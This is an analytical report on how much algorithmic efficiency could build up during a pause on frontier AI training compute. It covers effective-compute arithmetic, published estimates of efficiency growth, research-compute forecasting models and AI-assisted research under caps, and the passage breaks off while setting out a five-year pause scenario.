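# Algorithmic overhang during a pause on frontier AI training compute

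## What a compute pause stops, and what can build up meanwhile

An AI developer trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. Under several proposals for slowing AI down, a government, or a group of governments under a treaty, would set a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the training compute of any one model or on the chips that any one actor may hold or use. A cap does not by itself stop research into training methods, and better methods get more out of the same chips. Critics of a pause object that these gains would build up while it lasts and take effect all at once when it ends or when one party breaks it. The stored-up gap is usually called an overhang, and algorithmic overhang is the part that comes from better methods found during the pause.

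### Compute, methods and effective compute

For a fixed method, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a fairly smooth curve as its developers add compute, data and parameters. Researchers call these curves scaling laws, and developers have invested heavily based on them. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Cheaper chips account for only part of that growth, and most of the rest came from spending on larger clusters. The curves describe only prediction error, and particular skills can still appear without much warning.

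Methods are everything else that determines what a developer gets from a given amount of compute: the network design, the training procedure, the choice of data, and the balance between model size and quantity of data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) measures progress in methods by the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the old result with a tenth of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this measure to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the operations needed to train a series of networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet.

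The two factors multiply:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a chosen earlier method, and E is effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same capability by scaling up the earlier method alone. In Hernandez and Brown's example, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and efficiency on their image task grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this the more speculative part of their paper, and the 25-fold figure does come from a single task. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years.

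A compute cap acts on C. Whether it also restrains A, and by how much, depends on what sort of pause it belongs to.

### Four things called a pause

The best-known kind of compute pause caps the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts such a cap for a coalition led by the United States and China. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This ceiling is low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in wide use when they wrote, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

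The same draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them running at full capacity would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and half of 10^24 in a year, so the chip limit roughly matches the training limits. The match holds only as long as training with 10^24 FLOP produces models about as capable as it does today.

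Another option is to stop chip growth by ending either the production of more AI chips or the research that improves them. This could leave current training entirely legal. Scher and colleagues would instead track new chips and let existing ones keep running today's models.

A halt to all capability work is the broadest of the four. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents a temporary version as the simplest of its options. No company could improve its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. One way to enforce this would be to make companies spend all their compute on inference, which means running finished models for customers.

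*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes letting companies keep their chips but capping the share that goes to capabilities research, at 15% in its main estimate. This would restrict experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as well as final training runs. A cap only on training runs leaves most experiments untouched, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of new methods.

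### Counting the overhang

An overhang is the gap between the strongest system that the rules allow and the strongest that someone could build with the chips and methods that exist. Effective compute puts a number on it. The strongest system anyone could build has an E equal to all available compute times the best known efficiency. The strongest permitted system has an E equal to permitted compute times the efficiency of the methods in use. Divide one by the other, take logarithms, and the gap splits in two:

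overhang in powers of ten = log10(available compute / permitted compute) + log10(known efficiency / efficiency in use)

This report calls the parts the compute term and the methods term. Powers of ten are the natural unit because scaling laws depend on ratios, so going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP matters about as much as going from 10^25 to 10^26.

Suppose a cap is set at 10^24 FLOP, one developer's chips could supply 10^26, and nobody adds chips. Suppose also that researchers improve training efficiency threefold a year, the low end of the range of estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), which runs up to sixtyfold. After two years, efficiency has risen ninefold. The effect on the overhang depends on the terms of the cap.

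| Rule | Permitted compute (FLOP) | Efficiency in use | Effective compute of the strongest permitted system | Overhang (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one of the pause | 10^24 | 1 | 10^24 | 2.0 |
| Two years on: fixed cap, new methods free to use | 10^24 | 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.0 |
| Two years on: fixed cap, new methods forbidden | 10^24 | 1 | 10^24 | 2.95 |
| Two years on: cap lowered to offset new methods | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 | 10^24 | 2.95 |

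If the cap is fixed and developers are free to use new methods, the overhang stays the same size. Developers use each gain as soon as they have it, so the ninefold improvement makes legal models steadily better during the pause. When the cap is lifted, capability jumps only by what the hundredfold difference in compute provides, though it starts and finishes higher than it would have on day one. The objection, in its common form, therefore misdescribes this case. The risk here is that dangerous capability may arrive while the pause is still in force. Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for restricting research as well as compute, since limiting only one lets capabilities improve through the other.

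Efficiency gains turn into overhang when the rules hold capability itself fixed. The rules can do this by forbidding new methods. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would check that medium-scale training runs use only approved techniques. If research continues anyway, in secret or outside the coalition, known efficiency rises above efficiency in use and the methods term grows. The rules can also hold capability fixed with a ratcheting compute cap, which the authorities lower as methods improve. Everyone is using the new methods in this case, so the methods term stays at zero and the gap widens in the compute term, even though research caused all of the widening. Under a ratcheting cap, algorithmic overhang therefore has to mean the part of the gap that better methods caused, whichever term it appears in.

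A more direct way is to limit what models can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss one such suggestion from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would agree not to push perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches some concrete milestone. Until then, a developer that found a better method could use it only to reach the same limit with less compute, not to go past it.

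### Gains that depend on scale

The identity treats its two terms as separate quantities, which they may not be. It assumes that a method worth a factor of ten in a small training run is also worth ten in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, which replaced it and is now behind nearly all language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the paper's curves imply a 352-fold gain from switching to an early Transformer. Most of the later refinements it tested gave about the same benefit at every size.

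The 352 figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and the team warns that it is sensitive to the exact slope they fitted for the LSTM. The direction still seems solid enough to matter here. In symbols, A becomes a function of C, so lifting a cap on compute raises both at once.

Suppose a new method is worth 10 times the old one at the capped scale and 100 times at the scale of all available chips, and that those chips could supply 1,000 times the permitted compute. If everyone already uses the new method, the identity gives, in powers of ten, a compute term of 3, a methods term of 0, and an overhang of 3. The true gap is also 3 when measured against the new method, but it is 4 when measured against the old one (1,000 × 100 / 10 = 10,000). Gundlach and colleagues found the same dependence on the baseline in historical trends, where one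 sequence of models can show efficiency growing by 63% a year against the LSTM and not at all against a standard Transformer. The choice of baseline doesn't change the jump in capability, but anyone who forecasts that jump from experience with the old method, where each tenfold increase in compute added less capability, will guess too low.

Scale-dependence can also hide a method's value from researchers. A method that helps only in large runs looks mediocre under a cap, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones. If researchers write up such a method and nobody uses it, some algorithmic overhang does build up under a fixed cap. If they don't recognise its value during the cap, the method adds no overhang, and the gain comes only after large experiments resume. It is hard to say in advance which case would dominate.

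### The objection in 2023 and now

The overhang objection took its familiar form in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for six months. Scott Alexander's survey of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, summarizes the argument. AI improves through better algorithms and better hardware. A short pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, since researchers would have fewer big models to test ideas on, but it would not slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the accumulated hardware, and AI would advance in one jump instead of in steps. Steps are safer, on this view, because people can find and fix problems in weaker systems before they meet stronger ones.

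In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose estimated how much hardware could improve during a pause. Most pause proposals did not restrict chip research, and the price-performance of graphics chips had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would improve by a factor of 16 in ten years and 256 in twenty. Belrose argued that lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett worried about a pause that nobody manages to end on time, which would either collapse and release the overhang disastrously or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

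All of this is mainly about chips. Alexander's survey covers algorithmic progress separately, as a difficulty for a permanent stop, because training gets more efficient every year and will eventually be possible on a laptop. The overhang worry is still often about hardware. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning by the AI Futures Project that compute left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. But if methods improve threefold a year, they would produce Belrose's factor of 16 in about two and a half years, while chips would take ten.

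Methods are also harder to control than chips once they exist. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases its case for regulating chips on the fact that they are physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in a building that satellites can usually find. Inspectors can count chips and read their specifications, and only one actor can use a given chip at a time. But anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

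The parties to a treaty could estimate the compute term of an overhang from each other's chip stocks, but nobody could be sure how large the whole overhang was, because known efficiency includes methods that laboratories have kept secret. The parties could shrink the compute term by dismantling chips, but they have no way to remove existing methods and could only slow the development of new ones. This difference is smaller for secret methods, which do not spread by download, and any method is of little use without the chips to run it.

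The question became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He did so again in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejected an outright pause but supported coordination with China. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown agreement with China.

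## How fast training efficiency improves, with and without a compute cap

How large an algorithmic overhang could build up during a slowdown like the ones Amodei and Lifland propose depends on how fast researchers make training more efficient. All the direct measurements of that rate come from years without a cap, when companies bought more chips every year. The measured rates won't carry over to a pause unchanged, because the research that produced the efficiency gains also needed compute.

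### The historical rate

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected the size, amount of training text, and error in predicting standard test passages of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training text is worth more in a later model, by a percentage that compounds every year. Any fall in error that size and data can't account for therefore counts as the effect of better methods.

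By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The transformer alone gave as much improvement as using 7.2 times the compute, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

These numbers are out of date because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning (RL) that teaches models to reason through problems, has since become far more important. The estimate was also never precise, and with updated data its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The transformer figure is a single multiplier for models of every size, although Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from switching to transformers grows with scale.

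The estimate that training efficiency improves threefold a year is still used partly because other estimates are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with Amodei's guess of about fourfold and with another estimate of threefold, based on the falling price of running open models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price of running a model doesn't measure the compute used to train it.

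### Why later estimates run higher

The highest figure in common use comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher, the first-named author of the draft treaty described earlier, combined estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement was almost 60-fold, which means the required compute halved every two months. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

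The older estimate left out post-training, which improves benchmark scores, and this explains part of the gap between 3 and 60. Another part comes from the difference between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model has done. Frontier progress, which lets the best models surpass all earlier ones, can be much slower.

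Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows why. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a survey by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study. This is usually counted as a gain of more than thirtyfold, because the compute used to train the teacher is left out. But distillation doesn't give the teacher's developers a way to build a better teacher. Under a cap, it would keep working as long as models from before the pause stayed in use, but the gains would end once small legal models came close to the best of those. So the catch-up rate is the better guide to how soon a small hidden cluster could reproduce today's strongest models, and the frontier rate is the better guide to how far permitted models could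 go past them.

Some of the spread is noise. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks stop being useful after a year or two, so each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives an improvement of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million-fold. A commenter on Scher's post accepted that the cost of reaching benchmark scores falls 16- to 26-fold a year, or perhaps slightly less, but thought this overestimated catch-up progress in methods.

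More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated 6-fold growth a year with their main approach, and 10-fold and 20-fold with two others. The main approach assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho describes as potentially devastating an objection by the economist Parker Whitfill that growth could be as much as nine times slower than this paper estimated. Ho's best guess for all training methods together is now 10-fold a year.

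| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2×–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up progress, some post-training included | 16×–60×, with 20× expected for the next year | 2×–200× |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI | All training methods | 10× | 2×–50× |

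OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing it with other GPT models, Ho estimates that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. For frontier progress before 2026, threefold to tenfold a year seems the most defensible estimate, though a figure outside that range would not be surprising.

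### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal record of pretraining loss, which is the error its models make in predicting text before any post-training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

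This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency grew seven times as fast. Loss falls when developers find better methods, but also when they train with more compute or on more data resembling the test sample, which here is code. Separating these causes would require knowing each model's training compute as well as its loss. The acceleration is still striking, because ordinary scaling laws predict that each further reduction in loss will take more compute than the last.

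LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then caught up on unused compute in a few quick steps. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the steep line reflects a one-time release and is weak evidence of how fast researchers find new methods. It would also be a small, accidental version of what the overhang objection predicts for a pause, with methods accumulating while scale stays fixed.

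Better efficiency probably contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers gains in compute efficiency, as distinct from more compute, a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. The published curve is not enough to determine how large the contribution was.

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, released the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that the measure doesn't depend on RL. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

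In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how fast open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, improve when base-model loss is held fixed. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores of open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. So if a pause had frozen base-model loss and nothing else, open models would have kept improving at about half their pace. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to closed models, especially if post-training and extra computation at the time of use were the only legal ways to improve models. Developers would then put far more effort into both.

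### How much of the gain depends on scale

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that training efficiency improves less evenly than a yearly rate implies. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary for MIT FutureTech, reports that the refinements whose benefit did not depend on scale together improved efficiency less than tenfold. They accounted for under 10% of the total improvement when the team extrapolated to the 2025 frontier.

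Nearly all the rest came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and from what the team calls Chinchilla rebalancing, after a 2022 DeepMind study which found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. Both gains grow with scale. The full set of changes had the same effect as using 6.3 times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP, five powers of ten beyond the largest experiments, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

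If developers had adopted both changes and then frozen the size of their training runs, they would have kept the full benefit at that size. After that, efficiency would have grown only through the small refinements, which added less than tenfold over a decade, or at most about 26% a year. In reality, runs kept getting bigger, so efficiency measured against the old baseline kept rising even in years without important inventions. A cap on training compute removes that part of the historical growth rate.

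The 26% figure is too low for a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues relied on the literature for the contribution of better data instead of testing it, and they left out post-training.

Much of the improvement in training efficiency comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains hardly interacted, so a laboratory could have had most of one without the other. Together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

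That rate is below the historical threefold, and it was measured at a scale far below any proposed cap. But Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, and a test on small models captures little of that benefit. Such work would be less useful under a cap. Careful filtering of data may also matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

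None of this gives a clear estimate of progress at a fixed scale. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. A compute cap would not stop work on better data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of scale as weak evidence that forecasts based on past rates are wrong. The most likely error in forecasting progress under a cap is to take a rate from years of rapid scaling and assume all of it came from ideas.

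### What researchers could discover under a cap

Caps may also slow the search for ideas, because testing an idea takes compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from the models' predecessors. Barnett used the original paper for each innovation to estimate the total operations needed to train every model its researchers trained. The estimate for the transformer is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the hardware where the papers gave it.

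Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Testing them may still require many chips. Researchers tested one technique for splitting a model across processors on hardware equal to about 480 H100s. A limit on chips would therefore restrict this kind of work, but a limit on operations would not.

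For the other innovations, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

Barnett then checked which innovations would have fitted under various caps. A budget equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Both limits are much stricter than those in actual proposals. None of the 36 innovations used as much as 10^24 FLOP, which is where Scher and colleagues would set the limit for a single training run. The comparison overstates how close the innovations came to that limit, because Barnett's totals cover all the experiments in a paper, while the cap would apply to each training run separately.

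In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, competitors use eight H100s to train a language model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as they can. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the contest to measure progress because every record is fully documented. According to *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), a METR note, a breakthrough training procedure called Muon appeared as early as the third record, and deep ideas were still appearing at the 58th. However, the model has only 124 million parameters, and the contest doesn't document failed attempts.

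Barnett's count has the same weakness. Papers describe the experiments that worked, but the failures may have used far more compute, and so may the later large-scale tests that lead a company to adopt an idea. Ho quotes Alex Paino, a researcher on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations look good in small runs and then disappoint in large ones. These omissions make research seem to need less compute than it does. But Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and give up on ideas sooner. The count also omits closed laboratories and post-training, and it is hard to say whether this makes research seem to need more or less compute than it does.

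Barnett also gives every innovation the same weight, which is a serious limitation if two of them, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, produced most of the gain. The Chinchilla study used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper. A cap at the level of GPT-2 would have allowed the transformer paper but blocked the Chinchilla study, at least in the form DeepMind carried it out. So even if we know that half of the innovations would survive a cap, we know very little about how much of the progress would.

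The growth in compute used for research matters more for the length of a pause. If Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Researchers may be using more compute because the ideas that needed little are gone, in which case a fixed compute budget that covers a typical project today would be ten times too small in two and a half years. Or they may be using more because they have more, and could manage with less. Barnett found that compute used and hardware owned are correlated, which is consistent with both explanations. The disagreement about how a cap affects progress is largely about which explanation is right.

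### Forecasts that tie progress to compute

Forecasting models settle the matter by assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, borrow a standard equation from the economics of research. With A for algorithmic efficiency, as before, and X for experiment compute, it reads:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

The constant λ sets how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k is a scaling factor. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

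growth rate of A = k × X^λ / A^β

The numerator grows as companies buy chips, and the denominator grows as past efficiency gains accumulate. When experiment compute X grows at a steady rate, the numerator and denominator eventually grow at the same rate, and the growth rate of efficiency A settles at λ/β times that of X. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95. At that value, efficiency grows almost as fast as experiment compute. If experiment compute stops growing, efficiency growth eventually stalls.

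The paper applies this to METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. Under the equation, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that models will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for completing them 80% of the time.

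Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this against two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, as the theory requires, with some flattening at the top. That supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiment compute drives the discovery of methods, which is the assumption that matters for a pause. The historical trend can't isolate the effect of compute because everything grew steadily over the same years, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that their equation rules out a self-sustaining boom in software by design. In a version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.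 Because that version is linear, a complete stop in compute growth would eventually cut it by about 90%.

Progress continues after compute stops growing. For example, if β = 1 and A initially triples each year, then in the equation, freezing X makes A grow by the same amount every year rather than by the same factor.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency if X keeps growing | Efficiency if X is frozen |
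|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.5 |

A short pause would therefore lose little of the uncapped gain, and a long one would lose most of it. The choice of β is only for convenience, and a lower value would make progress fade more slowly.

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model is a more detailed forecast of this type that includes labour as well as compute. One of its milestones is an automated coder, a system that could take over the programming at an AI company. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, the model forecasts this milestone for 2030. If growth in both training and experiment compute stops at the start of 2027, the milestone moves to 2039, twelve years after the stop instead of three. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the milestone arrives in March 2031, about 2.2 years after the stop instead of 1.2.

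Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and in the model this slows to twofold by 2030. The modellers estimate from surveys and interviews with researchers that ten times as much experiment compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. A year's growth in compute therefore raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55. Labour contributes less, because the number of workers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year and a hundred times as much labour yields only about three times the effort. A year's hiring therefore adds a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. Compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, measured on a logarithmic scale.

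Freezing compute removes that 70%. The growth rate of efficiency then falls gradually towards 30% of what it would have been, averaging about half over the first dozen years. The freeze also stops training runs from getting larger, which slows progress by roughly another factor of two, and the two effects multiply to give the fourfold delay.

A pause in 2029 achieves less because it stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep using the ones they have. By then they have several times as many as in 2027 and much less progress left to make before the milestone. The result therefore depends on how close the milestone is when the pause begins, and the forecasters behind it now think it is much closer. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all of them expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A pause at the start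 of 2027 would now resemble the old 2029 case more than the old 2027 one, with a slowdown closer to twofold than fourfold.

These forecasts conflict with Barnett's conclusion less than it seems, because they assume a different policy, a freeze on the growth of all research compute across a company or the world. Barnett tests whether one project would have fitted within a budget, not how many projects a fixed stock of chips can support. A cap on individual training runs is closer to Barnett's case. It may even increase total experiment compute, since companies could run experiments on the chips they can't use for a giant final run. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern about limits on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of RL, and they could spend the time looking for better training methods.

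If only run size is capped, a fair first guess is the historical rate of efficiency improvement minus the part that depends on scale. A freeze on all research compute should noticeably slow the search for new methods within a year or two, if the modellers are right that compute is the main constraint. Their survey answers are the best evidence for that so far, but they are weak evidence because the respondents were guessing how much losing their compute would affect them and have never had to work without it.

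### AI systems as researchers on permitted chips

All these forecasts are based on a period when people did most of the research. That is changing, and a cap on training does not stop models that are already trained from doing research. As *The Closing Window* points out, models that could automate AI research might improve methods quickly through inference alone, which most pause proposals allow.

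The speed-up may already be visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI help with the research. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't reconstruct the argument. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the public figure that Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he takes this to mean that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output.

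In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour explains the recent doubling in the pace of AI progress. On a public index of capabilities, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's speed-up, one might expect the industry's best models to have accelerated twice, to about four times the original pace, but they didn't. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got large-scale RL working later. This is a good objection to treating the doubling as a measure of AI labour, though both causes could have contributed.

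A limit on compute makes experiments scarce, so the most relevant skill during a pause is getting more out of each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency had been doubling about every three months.

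Using experiments 2.3 times as well is like having 2.3 times as much experiment compute, which would raise research effort about 1.4-fold at the AI Futures Model's conversion rate. That would roughly make up for one year of the compute growth lost to a freeze. If the efficiency of using experiments kept doubling every three months, it would rise 16-fold in a year, and research effort would triple. Research effort would then be growing faster than growth in chips has ever made it grow, and a freeze on experiment compute would no longer slow research. But eight tasks are too few to support this extrapolation, and a researcher who already picks nearly the best experiment each time has little left to gain.

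Inventing a new method looks harder for AI models than choosing good experiments. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could match a recent training method developed by humans. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the method. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of it, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. Both this test and *TasteVal* use small experiments that a cap would still allow, so they are more relevant here than most measures of AI ability.

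Work on data may suit automated researchers better. Patel and Han report an observation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by training on one selection of data after another and keeping what works. Better data accounts for much of the recent gain in training efficiency, and small runs can test it, so under a compute cap AI labour would probably first speed up efficiency gains by improving data.

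The process could accelerate itself if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, because better AI researchers could then produce still better ones on the same chips. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho argues that these estimates credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, and for that reason leans against a runaway process without ruling it out. In the AI Futures Model, however many AI programmers a company runs, they can raise research effort at most 15-fold because they run out of compute for experiments.

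## How large the jump could be when a pause ends

Compounding these rates over the length of a pause gives a rough estimate of the jump at its end. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considers a case where all progress in AI capabilities is banned for five years while hardware keeps improving, and the ban then ends all at once. If methods also keep improving during those five years, the jump could be larger, depending on what the rules allow during the ban.

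### Five years under three sets of rules

This example assumes, for illustration, that researchers would triple algorithmic efficiency every year without a pause, and that a pause halves their pace. Five years of research during the pause would then achieve what two and a half would have otherwise, raising efficiency by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16. The halving is a guess, but it is roughly the average slowdown that the AI Futures Model forecasts over a dozen years when research compute stops growing.

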